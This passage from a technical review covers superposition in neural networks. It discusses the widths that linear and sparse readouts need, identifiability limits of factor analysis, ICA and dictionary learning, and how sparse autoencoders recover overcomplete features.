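| pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues suspected that this tidiness was at least partly peculiar to their model. Bal's (2026) replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, supports this suspicion for extreme cases. Bal trained networks with 160 features in 20 dimensions, with each feature zero 99% of the time. The networks represented every feature, but each direction overlapped slightly with very many others instead of belonging to a small shape.

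The toy models also tended to use superposition when features were rare and PCA when they were strongly correlated. When two features always occurred together and there was too little room for both, the network stored their first principal component, (a + b)/√2, and dropped the difference between them. It did this more as the features became common, and when they were zero less than about half the time, the whole solution was equivalent to PCA.

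Even with superposition, a layer may not represent every feature. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) tested this in larger toy models with 10,000 equally important and equally common features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow layers represented some features strongly and others hardly at all, while wide layers represented them all. The change came at a width proportional to about E log(m/E), where E is the average number of active features and m is the total number of features. That expression is about 265 here. On both sides of the change, the network represented more features than it had dimensions.

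### The width each readout needs

The number of dimensions a layer needs depends on how its features must be read. Garg and colleagues distinguish the claim that activity is a weighted sum of feature directions from the much more demanding claim that a fixed linear readout can recover every feature from that sum. People often treat the two claims as one.

Suppose the readout must recover all m features to within an error ε for every combination of k active ones. One way to guarantee this is to keep every overlap below ε/k, so that k overlaps with the same sign add up to less than ε. Since random directions have overlaps of about 1/√d, this requires a width d of order k² log m. Garg and colleagues proved that no other choice of directions and readouts can do much better. If the layer is too narrow, every large group of features contains two that interfere. Some feature must then have 2k others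 that each disturb its reading by more than ε/k. At least k of those disturbances have the same sign, so activating those k features together pushes the error above ε.

A nonlinear method can recover the features from far fewer dimensions. It finds the list f that has the smallest sum of absolute values among those satisfying Df = x. For suitable dictionaries, including most random ones, this recovers every combination of k features exactly when the width is on the order of k log(m/k). The result comes from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements.

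The required width grows quadratically with k when a linear readout must work for every combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, required only that the readout work for a typical input. Overlaps with random signs partly cancel, so k of them add up to about √k times a single overlap rather than k times. The required width is then on the order of k log m.

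| readout | inputs it must handle | order of width | for m = 100,000 and k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | every combination | k² log m | 4,600 |
| linear | typical combinations | k log m | 230 |
| sparse optimization | every combination | k log(m/k) | 170 |

The last column omits constant factors, which can be large. With an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula requires about 2,700 dimensions when there is no noise. At the same settings, the construction that covers every combination requires about 88,000, not much less than one dimension for each of 100,000 features. Linear readouts can therefore use far fewer dimensions than features only if occasional failures are acceptable.

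Garg and colleagues also found that adding a constant and an activation function such as ReLU hardly improves the worst case. In the example of two features in one dimension, the ReLU readout did well on average because both features were rarely active at once, but it always failed when they were. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap between typical and worst-case inputs for features that are either on or off. With suitable directions, a ReLU readout can identify the active features in most random inputs when up to about d/log m are active, but it can guarantee success on every input only up to about √d.

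All these widths grow with the logarithm of m, so even a linear readout can handle exponentially many features if few are active at once. The widths also apply only when the directions are known or the designer can choose them. Finding unknown directions from recorded activity is a separate problem.

### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it stores, such as "a cat and a car are both present". Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the resources this takes. They considered a network whose weights can be set to compute any list of M such pairwise combinations, in any order.

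Counting gives a lower bound on the width d that a layer needs to compute M combinations. The combinations can be arranged in M! orders, so specifying one order takes about M log M bits. A d × d layer has d² weights, so if each weight stores a few bits and the network has a few layers, d must be at least on the order of √(M log M). Storing the M results takes only about log M dimensions when few are active. Doubling a layer's width therefore roughly squares the number of features it can store but only about quadruples the number it can compute. Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to networks that can be set to compute any list of combinations. A network built for one particular list may need much less width.

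One such fixed task is to compute all pairwise combinations of m on/off features. Hänni and colleagues (2024) designed a layer for it in which each neuron receives a random subset of the features and fires only if at least two of them are active. To test whether a pair is active, the readout averages the neurons connected to both features. Other active features sometimes make those neurons fire too, but their effects mostly average out. When the inputs are also in superposition, a width of roughly √m is enough, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor for accuracy.

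*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives more exact figures for the same pairwise task, assuming random directions and k much smaller than m. The stored vector needs between 2k log m and 16k log m dimensions. The upper figure applies when the expected number of wrong outputs must approach zero and the firing threshold is halfway between one active feature and two. The lower figure applies when all the outputs need only be right with high probability and the threshold is chosen optimally. These widths don't contradict Adler and Shavit's bound, because Li and colleagues count only the stored vector and give each pair its own output unit, which makes 499,500 output units for 1,000 features.

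It is less clear when training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues review experiments on a network with 50 hidden neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to 100 features. The network beat a baseline that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. A later study traced the advantage to a side effect of the set-up, which had added a linear mixture of the inputs to the target, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixture. In a third study, also without the mixture, a network trained on squared error again handled only half the features. Training on the fourth power of the error, which gives large errors more weight, spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons, with 10 to 12 features sharing each neuron.

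### Polysemantic neurons as evidence

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to several features. But neurons can respond to several features even when the layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In the first section's example, rotating two perpendicular features made both neurons polysemantic.

The type of layer affects whether we should expect features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that some activation vectors, such as word embeddings, pass straight into another linear step. If we rotate such a vector and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, the model is exactly the same. Nothing then distinguishes the individual units from other directions, so we should expect units to respond to a mix of features, however many features there are. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each unit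 separately, which makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident during training, even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. With random starting weights, the same neuron can happen to be the best starting point for two features. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can then keep both features there even though other neurons are free. If 100 features each settled on one of 512 neurons at random, about ten pairs would share a neuron. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

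Bal found that too little training can also make features appear to be in superposition. In a network with 20 features and 20 dimensions, where each feature was zero 99% of the time, 82% of the features seemed to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. The network took this long to separate the features because each one appeared in so few training examples. Neither overlapping directions nor polysemantic neurons are therefore enough to establish that a layer has more features than dimensions (m > d).

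Some neurons may only look polysemantic because of how researchers test them. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs share a word. A neuron that fires for both river banks and savings banks may just be detecting the word "bank". Coarse categories cause a similar problem. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron in the language model GPT-2 as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class of text. In a set of film reviews split into two classes, the most active neurons for each class overlapped by more than 60%, but these neurons may be responding to what the reviews have in common.

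### Evidence from trained networks

The output layer is the clearest case of m > d in a trained language model, because its features are known in advance. The model must score every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and each token has its own direction. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions. This case also favours superposition, since only one token comes next.

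Liu and colleagues (2025) used this layer to test a prediction from the toy models. If overlaps between many stored features cause most of the error, the error should fall in proportion to 1/d as the model gets wider. Across a set of openly available language models, they found that it fell as 1/d to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. Shi and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues didn't measure the intermediate layers, and that a similar exponent doesn't show that overlap is the cause.

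Nobody has a list of features to check against for intermediate layers, but word embeddings show that one vector can combine several meanings. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite work that broke down the embedding of "tie" into a few shared components, the largest of which were close to words about clothing and sports results. In larger models, sparse autoencoders have since produced interpretable latents that far outnumber the units, but researchers choose the number of latents in advance.

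Borobia and colleagues provide some evidence that such dictionaries reflect what a network has learned. They examined 40 published matrices, most from sparse autoencoders. All had more interference than random dictionaries of the same shape, by up to about 20%. When sparse autoencoders were trained in the same way on a model with random weights, their interference stayed within 0.7% of the theoretical minimum. The trained model's activity must therefore have had some structure that the random model's lacked. The comparison shows that the directions are unevenly arranged, but not how many features there are.

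Adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause a mistake, offer a more indirect test. If features overlap, an attacker can activate many of them slightly, so their interference adds up at one output. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that attacks on small classifiers closely followed the overlaps between classes. When they gave the classifier as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed. In image classifiers trained on photographs, attacks also matched the overlaps more closely as the researchers narrowed the layer before the output. These results support the mechanism in networks where researchers impose a shortage of dimensions, but don't show that ordinary networks have such a shortage.

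A more direct test would be to define more than d features beforehand and show that a specified readout recovers them all from the layer. This still wouldn't show that the network uses them. Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable networks with random weights make every pairwise combination of their inputs readable, even though no training has given those combinations a purpose. To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the output changes as expected.

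## When more factors than neurons can be recovered from activity

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, but a researcher who records its activity doesn't directly observe the dictionary D or the factor values f. D and f are identifiable if the activity and the stated assumptions allow only one answer, apart from the order and scale of the factors. Assuming fewer factors than neurons (m < d) isn't enough on its own, because factor analysis can't distinguish a set of factors from a rotated set. Dropping that assumption allows even more answers, so other constraints are needed to rule them out.

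### What a covariance matrix can reveal

PCA and factor analysis use only the mean and covariance of the activity. The rank of the covariance matrix is the number of dimensions the activity spans, which can't exceed the number of neurons, d. Suppose 20 independent factors of variance 1 drive 10 neurons without noise. The covariance is DDᵀ, where D is the 10 × 20 matrix of the factors' weights on the neurons. It also equals EEᵀ, where the 10 columns of E are the principal components, each multiplied by the square root of its variance. Ten factors therefore explain the covariance as well as 20 do.

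If the factors are normally distributed, statistics beyond the mean and covariance can't distinguish the 20 factors from the 10 either. Weighted sums of independent normal variables are also normal, and a normal distribution is determined by its mean and covariance. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, express this in terms of cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the mean and variance, followed by measures of skew and heavy tails. For a normal variable, every cumulant after the variance is zero. The 20 factors and the 10 factors therefore produce the same distribution of activity, and collecting more samples can't separate them.

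Factor analysis reaches its limit sooner, because it also has to estimate each neuron's private noise. Of the model's (m + 1)d values, m(m − 1)/2 are redundant because rotating the factors changes nothing. The rest don't outnumber the d(d + 1)/2 separate entries of the covariance matrix if

(d − m)² ≥ d + m

This is the Ledermann bound, from 1937. For 10 neurons it allows at most 6 factors, which use 55 free values to fit 55 entries; seven factors would need 59. For 100 neurons the limit is 86. As the number of neurons grows, the limit gets proportionally closer to it but never reaches it.

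Ledermann's bound was a rule of thumb, because counting equations does not prove that a solution is unique. According to *Multi-Channel Factor Analysis* (2024), Shapiro, and later Bekker and ten Berge, proved it as a theorem. *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2017) states that if m is strictly below the bound, almost every model has only one possible split between shared and private variance. For 10 neurons, this covers up to five factors, because six lies exactly on the bound. *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) adds that some models above the bound also have a unique split, with m as large as d − 1, which is still below d.

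The covariance doesn't set an upper limit on the true number of factors either. *Cover It Up! Bipartite Graphs Uncover Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (2022) cites Reiersøl's 1950 result that if a model with some number of factors fits, infinitely many models with more factors fit too. A researcher who wants to find more factors than neurons needs information that the covariance lacks. According to *Sparse Linear Identifiable Multivariate Modeling* (2010), this information usually comes from assuming that the factors are not normally distributed.

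### Three features in a plane

A small example shows where this information lies. Two neurons represent three features, whose directions point at 0°, 120° and 240°:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Activity is measured from a baseline, so it can be negative. Only one feature is active at a time. Each feature is active equally often and, to begin with, always at strength 1. The average activity is then zero, each neuron has a variance of ½, and the covariance between the neurons is zero.

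PCA finds the same variance in every direction, so its two components are arbitrary. Factor analysis finds no shared variance and would attribute all the variance to noise private to each neuron. But anyone who plotted the activity would see three separate points, or three rays if the features varied in strength, and could read the feature directions off the plot.

The average cube of the activity contains information about the factors' directions that the variance lacks. Along a direction at angle θ, the average square is ½ whatever the angle, but the average cube is ¼ cos 3θ, which is largest at 0°, 120° and 240°. For a round cloud of normally distributed points, the average cube would be zero in every direction.

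### When two codes give the same activity

Even a researcher who knows the three directions may be unable to work out which features are active. If two features can be active at once, and their values can be positive or negative, then

v₁ + v₂ = (0.5, 0.87) = −v₃

The codes f = (1, 1, 0) and f = (0, 0, −1) give the same activity, so no method can distinguish them. Choosing the code with fewer active features gives the second, which is wrong whenever the first is the true code.

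The spark of a dictionary measures how well it avoids such coincidences. It is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that a weighted sum of them, with weights that aren't all zero, comes to zero. No two of the three directions are parallel, but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. If at most k features are active at once, every code is unique when

spark(D) > 2k

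If two codes give the same activity, D maps their difference to zero. Each code has at most k nonzero entries, so the difference has at most 2k. If every set of 2k columns is linearly independent, the difference must be zero and the codes are the same. In the example, this independence condition holds for k = 1 but fails for k = 2. The difference between the two codes above is (1, 1, 1), which uses all three columns.

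The made-up layer in the first section also has a spark of 3, so its activity was unambiguous only when one factor was active.

The spark condition limits the number of active features, k, but not the total number, m. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1, and the condition can hold only if d is at least 2k. Random dictionaries almost always have a spark of d + 1. In principle, 10 neurons are therefore enough to identify up to five active features out of any number, assuming noiseless activity and a search through every possible combination. For the practical methods in the previous section, the number of neurons required grows slowly with m.

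Knowing the signs of the feature values also helps, as in the previous section's example with three colours. If the values can only be positive, the three rays divide the plane into sectors, and each point can be written in only one way as a sum of vectors along the two rays bordering its sector. This works even though the spark condition fails for k = 2.

But this works only if the researcher knows the directions. If all three are rotated by 10°, the new rays also divide the plane into three sectors, so every point can still be represented with at most two positive values. The rule therefore doesn't determine which dictionary is correct.

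### Recovering an unknown dictionary

In compressed sensing, the researcher knows D and needs to find only f, but with recorded activity D has to be found as well. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the same spark condition is still enough if there are enough samples of the right kind. Any dictionary with m columns that explains every sample with at most k active factors must then match the original, apart from the order and scale of its columns.

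The proof is short for k = 1. Suppose another dictionary with three columns explains every point in the three-feature example using one factor at a time. Then each of v₁, v₂ and v₃ must be a multiple of one of the new dictionary's columns. No two of them can be multiples of the same column, because they aren't parallel. The new dictionary therefore contains the same three directions.

When two features are active together, the points lie on planes instead of rays, with one plane for each pair of features. The plane for features 1 and 2 and the plane for features 1 and 3 meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. The general proof also intersects the subspaces that different combinations of features span. This requires enough dimensions for the planes to be distinct. In the two-neuron example, all the planes coincide, so intersecting them doesn't identify the direction of any feature.

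The proof needs enough samples to establish each subspace. One version uses k + 1 random samples from every combination of k features, or

(k + 1) × (number of ways to choose k features from m)

For 16 features with three active, 2,240 samples are enough to guarantee a unique answer. For 4,096 features with 20 active, the sufficient number is about 10⁵⁵, while Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors. Far fewer samples are probably needed in practice. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeded with less data in computer experiments with moderate compression. They also note that their theorems don't guarantee that any particular algorithm will find the unique answer. The search can get stuck in a poor solution.

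Hillar and Sommer were motivated by communication between brain areas. Usually only a small fraction of the neurons in one area send fibres to another, so the receiving area gets a compressed version of the activity. If the original code is sparse enough, the receiving area could recover it by learning a dictionary for the compressed signals, without information about how they were compressed. They illustrated this with small patches of photographs, compressed by random mixing to half as many numbers. The learned dictionary looked like noise, but its factor values matched those that sparse coding finds in the uncompressed patches, so a dictionary can be correct even if its columns look meaningless.

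Independent component analysis (ICA) identifies a dictionary by assuming that the factors are statistically independent and not normally distributed. It doesn't assume that only a few factors are active. Wang and Seigal review the case where there are more factors than neurons. If no factor is normal, the activity determines D exactly when no two of its columns are parallel, however many columns there are. If one factor is normal, almost every dictionary is still identifiable as long as m is at most d(d − 1)/2, or 45 factors for 10 neurons. If two are normal, they can be rotated into each other, as in factor analysis.

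However, when there are more factors than neurons (m > d), ICA's assumptions determine only the dictionary and not the factor values. Many values of f are consistent with each activation vector, and assuming the factors are independent isn't enough to identify the right one. Sparsity can determine both the dictionary and the values. The table compares the limits for 10 neurons with unlimited samples. The samples are noiseless except in the factor analysis case, which includes private noise.

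| assumption about the factors | most factors for 10 neurons | what the activity determines if m > d |
|---|---|---|
| independent and normal (factor analysis) | 6 | not applicable |
| independent, one normal | 45 for almost every dictionary | the dictionary |
| independent, none normal | no limit | the dictionary |
| at most five active at once | no limit | the dictionary and the factor values |

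These limits are a poor guide to how much data a method needs. ICA relies on higher-order statistics, and 100 neurons have about 4.4 million distinct fourth-order entries, compared with 5,050 in the covariance matrix. Algorithms can also have their own limits. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) describes one limited to d(d + 1)/2 factors for d neurons, or 55 for 10 neurons.

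### Networks trained to classify

All these results assume that activity is a weighted sum of factors. It isn't obvious why this should be true of a network with many nonlinear layers. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) proposed in *From superposition to sparse codes* that training a network to classify its inputs makes its activity a linear function of the factors behind those inputs, and that sparse coding then separates the individual factors. Nobody knows the true factors in real data, so researchers have to test how easily people can interpret the results instead of checking them directly.

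In one illustration, an image classifier was shown separate pictures of an elephant and a pink ball, then a picture of both. The sum of the network's activity for the first two pictures was close to its activity for the third. Over 10 such examples, the similarity was significant in the network's activity but not in the pixels, which suggests that the additivity came from the network rather than from the pixels.

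Klindt and colleagues acknowledged a gap in the argument. The theorem behind the first step assumed that the network had exactly as many neurons as factors, but sparse coding is most useful when there are fewer neurons than factors. The published version, *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), keeps the three steps.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) addresses this gap. In its model, m factors produce an input through an unknown nonlinear function that loses no information. A network turns the input into the activity of d neurons, a linear readout of those neurons gives a score for each class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The true class probabilities are also a softmax of weighted sums of the factors. Zhou and Klindt define the effective dimensionality, q, as the number of independent weighted sums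 that affect these probabilities. For example, if 16 factors affect the labels through only eight independent combinations, then q = 8.

Their main results depend on how q compares with the number of neurons:

- With at least q neurons, every network that reaches the lowest possible loss represents the factors linearly, in the part of its activity that the readout uses.
- With fewer than q neurons, the best network is nonlinear in all but exceptional cases, and a linear function of the factors no longer describes its activity.

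To prove the first result, Zhou and Klindt note that a network with at least q neurons can match the true probabilities exactly, so the best network does. In the true model, the logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is a weighted sum of the factors; in the network, it is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. These sums must be equal for every pair of classes, which is possible only if the relevant activity is linear in the factors. A network with fewer than q neurons can't match the probabilities, so the first step of the proof fails.

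Linear activity can still mix the factors, and Zhou and Klindt give two sets of conditions for separating them. In one, each class has its own typical factor values, and the network has as many neurons as factors (d = m = q). The factors and the activity are never negative, and among the networks that classify equally well, training selects the one with the least total activity for a fixed amount of variation within classes. Each neuron then represents a single factor, because mixing two factors in one neuron would add a positive cross term to the total activity.

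The other set of conditions allows more factors than neurons. It requires that at most k factors are active at once, that the network has at least q neurons, and that the matrix combining the m factors into the q relevant sums has a spark above 2k. The trained network then loses exactly the same information about the factors as that matrix does. The spark condition ensures that no two sparse codes give the same q sums, so no two produce the same activity, and someone who knows how the network mixes the factors can recover all of them.

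This replaces the assumption that there are fewer factors than neurons (m < d) with two others. There can be more factors than neurons, but the number of combinations of factors that matter for the task, q, cannot exceed the number of neurons, and only a few factors can be active at once. For example, a network with eight neurons can represent 16 factors in this way only if the labels depend on at most eight combinations of them. Nobody knows q for a real language model or brain area, so it is hard to say whether one meets this condition.

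The theorem also does not fully explain why sparse autoencoders work, although Zhou and Klindt present it as an explanation. It guarantees a unique code if the mixing matrix is known. A sparse autoencoder has to learn that matrix from the activity alone, which requires further conditions like those of Hillar and Sommer.

### Testing the theory

Zhou and Klindt tested the boundary on simulated data with q = 8, using networks with 2 to 10 neurons. For all three distributions of factors they tried, a nonlinear network predicted the class probabilities better than a linear one when there were fewer than 8 neurons. Both were almost perfect with 8 or more.

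A second simulation had more factors than neurons, with 16 factors, eight neurons and q = 8. One, two or three factors were active at a time. The researchers trained the network and then tried to recover the factors in three ways:

| method | what it had access to | result |
|---|---|---|
| sparse regression | the activity and the mixing matrix | nearly perfect for one, two or three active factors |
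| ordinary linear regression | the activity and examples of the true factor values | explained about half of the variance |
| dictionary learning | the activity alone | correlation with the true factors of about 0.86 for one active factor, and clearly lower for two and three |

Linear regression levelled off near q/m = 8/16. The previous section's example with two features in one dimension had the same limit of one half. A linear readout of eight numbers can't determine 16 independent ones, however accurately the network has learned.

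The results for dictionary learning matter most for real recordings, where both the dictionary and the factor values are unknown. In theory, the code is unique at all three levels of sparsity, so ambiguous codes can't explain the decline. Lack of data is probably not the main cause either. The training set had 5,000 samples, and Hillar and Sommer's formula gives 2,240 for three active factors if the samples cover the combinations evenly. It seems more likely that the algorithm failed to find the right dictionary, even with only 16 factors.

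This simulation also could not test whether a nonlinear network learns to undo a nonlinear input, because its network was linear by design and received the factors directly. Zhou and Klindt did use nonlinear networks and inputs in their tests of single-factor neurons, but with five factors and five neurons. In those tests, the activity became linear in the factors, as predicted. Separating the factors took longer and depended on the settings. Only 3 of 10 runs came close within a million training steps, but all 10 did when the researchers added a penalty on large weights. Negative factor values were a serious problem. The correlation between neurons and factors fell from 0.99 to 0.05 when each factor value had an even chance of changing sign.

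Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction on real networks and brains. If two systems have both learned the true factors, a neuron that clearly represents one factor should have a counterpart in the other system. They scored how consistent each neuron's preferred inputs were and compared this score with the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in the other system. The two measures were positively related in all 12 comparisons between image classifiers, and more weakly so for language models.

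The brain data came from 110 neurons in one macaque and 58 in another. The neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognizing objects, and both animals saw the same 3,200 images. The correlation between the two scores was 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.099) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.31). Both correlations are weak, and neither is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. Even a strong correlation would have other explanations, since less noisy neurons would tend to score higher on both measures. It also wouldn't show that the cortex has more factors than neurons, because the test doesn't count factors or neurons.

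### Features that always occur together

Sparsity can't separate features that always occur together. Suppose features 1 and 2 are always active at the same time. If their strengths are always in the same ratio, the activity contains only one direction, a mixture of v₁ and v₂, and the data contain no evidence that there are two features. If their strengths vary separately, the activity spans a plane, but sparsity can't determine which two directions in the plane are the features, which is the rotation problem on a smaller scale.

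*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) turns this into a precise condition, the singleton intersection property. Each feature must be the only member shared by all the groups of active features that include it. Four features that occur in the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1} meet the condition, since the two pairs that include any given feature share nothing else. The data therefore don't have to include every possible combination, which helps because many combinations of real features never occur. But if every picture of a car in a data set also shows a road, the condition fails for the car.

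### What a sparse autoencoder loses

Uniqueness theorems describe the best that any method could do. A sparse autoencoder uses one very simple method, so it can fail even when the answer is unique. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified version whose encoder and decoder share weights, with no added constants and no sparsity penalty. For regular arrangements of features, such as three directions 120° apart, they showed that the true dictionary gives the lowest reconstruction error, but the latents it produces don't generally equal the feature values.

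In one of their examples, the three features have values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the autoencoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No method could have recovered the original values with certainty, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out, so 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give the same activity. Of all the codes that give this activity, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 is the only one with no negative values and at most two active features, but the autoencoder doesn't return that one either. Cui and colleagues proved full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active at once.

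Giving the encoder its own weights doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) compared the autoencoder with methods that search for the best sparse code separately for each input. An autoencoder instead applies the same one-step encoder to every input. This is faster but less accurate, and the loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. They proved that if there are more features than neurons and at least two features can be active at once, no such encoder recovers every sparse code.

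The proof compares inputs where one feature is active with inputs where two are. When only feature 1 is active, latent 1 must equal its value, and every other latent must be zero or negative before the encoder sets negative values to zero. The same applies to feature 2. When both are active, latent 1 receives the sum of their contributions, which must still equal the value of feature 1, so feature 2 must contribute exactly zero to latent 1 rather than a negative amount. Repeating this for every pair shows that each latent can respond to only one feature. Before negative values are set to zero, the latents would then have m independent directions, but a matrix can't produce that many from activity with only d dimensions.

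The theorem concerns perfect recovery of every possible code. It doesn't rule out an autoencoder that is nearly right on most inputs, or an encoder with several layers. O'Neill and colleagues compared autoencoders with a method that searches for each code separately, using simulations with 16 features, eight neurons and three active features. When both methods had to learn the dictionary as well as the codes, the separate search gave correlations with the true values more than 10% higher than the autoencoder's. When the researchers trained encoders on the true codes, one with an extra layer did better than the standard encoder, and its advantage was slightly larger with 1,000 features and 200 neurons.

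The advantage of searching did not carry over to a real language model. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 columns on a 768-dimensional layer of GPT-2, and used another language model to write and test explanations of 500 latents from each. The standard autoencoder and the search method both had a median score of about 0.6, while the encoder with an extra layer reached 0.83. The researchers suspect they had not tuned the search method well enough. The scores are also a weaker test than the simulations, because they measure how well a short description predicts when a latent is active, and a latent can be easy to describe without matching any factor that the network uses.

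## How sparse autoencoders learn an overcomplete dictionary

The sparse autoencoder is a simplified version of sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed in the 1990s as a model of the visual cortex. Sparse coding also allows more factors than inputs. In the visual cortex model, each factor corresponds to a neuron, while a sparse autoencoder uses the activity of neurons as its data.

### Sparse coding of images

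Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to edges or bars at a particular orientation and scale in a small part of the visual field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) tested whether describing natural images with few active neurons would produce cells like these. They cut small patches from photographs and modelled each patch as a weighted sum of patterns. This is x ≈ Df again, where x now lists the brightness of the patch's pixels, each column of D is a pattern, and each entry of f is the activity of one model cell.

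For each patch, their algorithm searches for the values of f that minimize

(squared reconstruction error) + λ Σ S(fᵢ)

where λ sets the importance of sparsity and S is a cost for activity, such as ln(1 + f²). Suppose one solution spreads its activity over two cells, (1, 1), and another with the same total squared activity concentrates it in one, (1.41, 0). The first costs 2 ln 2, or 1.39, and the second costs ln 3, or 1.10. After finding f, the algorithm changes the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error and moves on to more patches.

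After about 400,000 patches, nearly all the patterns were small and oriented, much like the preferred stimuli of simple cells. Most principal components of image patches instead spread over the whole patch. Olshausen and Field got identical-looking components from images with the same spatial frequencies as natural scenes but random phases, because PCA uses only the average correlations between pixels, which remain intact when randomizing the phases destroys the edges.

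Sparsity probably explains most of the difference between this result and PCA's, because the dictionary was mildly overcomplete at most. The main run used 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels. The researchers had filtered out the finest detail, so the patches had fewer than 256 dimensions that mattered. A sharp cut at the filter's main frequency would leave about 120 dimensions, fewer than the 192 patterns.

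Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, gave more attention to the overcomplete case. When patterns overlap, sparsity activates only the ones needed for a given image, so a cell's response also depends on which other cells could explain the same part of the image and is no longer a linear function of the pixels. They suggested that this might explain the weak nonlinearities of real simple cells. Making the dictionary much larger seems to have helped only a little with practical tasks. Olshausen (2013), in *Highly overcomplete sparse coding*, reported modest gains in removing noise from images.

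Interpretability researchers use the same equation, but the neurons have changed places:

| | model of visual cortex | sparse autoencoder on a network |
|---|---|---|
| data x | pixels | activity of d neurons |
| factor values f | activity of model neurons | SAE latents |
| overcomplete means | more neurons than pixels | more latents than neurons |

Each neuron in the cortical model represents one factor, so the model has as many factors as neurons, regardless of the number of pixels. Even if the visual cortex is highly overcomplete, with many more neurons than inputs, that isn't evidence that a brain area represents more factors than it has neurons.

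### Inside a sparse autoencoder

Olshausen and Field's algorithm runs a separate search for every patch. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with an encoder that computes all the latents in one step. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W is a matrix with m rows and d columns, b is a learned constant for each unit and c is a learned constant for each latent. Each row of W gives one latent its own weighted sum of the units. The decoder then rebuilds the activity as

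x̂ = Df + b

The expansion factor is the ratio m/d, the number of latents divided by the number of units. For example, an autoencoder in *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for methods of separating the properties that a language model represents, has 16,384 latents for 4,096 units, so its expansion factor is 4.

The constants in c usually end up negative, which suppresses weak interference, as in the toy models of superposition. TopK also suppresses interference, by replacing the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero. Gao and colleagues (2024) adopted it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

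A layer with two units and three feature directions, (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), shows how the two rules differ. Suppose the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder:

| active features | activity x | readings | ReLU with c = −1.2 | TopK with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first, at strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 1.2, 0 | 0.8, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| first, at strength 5 | (5, 0) | 5, 3, 0 | 3.8, 1.8, 0 | 5, 0, 0 |
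| first and third, at strength 2 | (2, 2) | 2, 2.8, 2 | 0.8, 1.6, 0.8 | 0, 2.8, 0 |

The ReLU suppresses the false reading of the second feature when the first is weak, but not when it is strong. TopK gives the correct result in both cases. In the last row, where two features are active, TopK with k = 1 selects the one feature that is absent. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and the basic version uses the same k for simple and complicated inputs.

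Training adjusts W, D and the constants to reduce a loss. For a ReLU autoencoder, the loss for one activation vector is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, an L1 penalty that adds up the latents' values. Counting the active latents would match the goal better, but the count stays the same when the weights change by a tiny amount, so training would have no gradient to follow. The columns of D need a fixed length, usually 1. Otherwise, halving every latent and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

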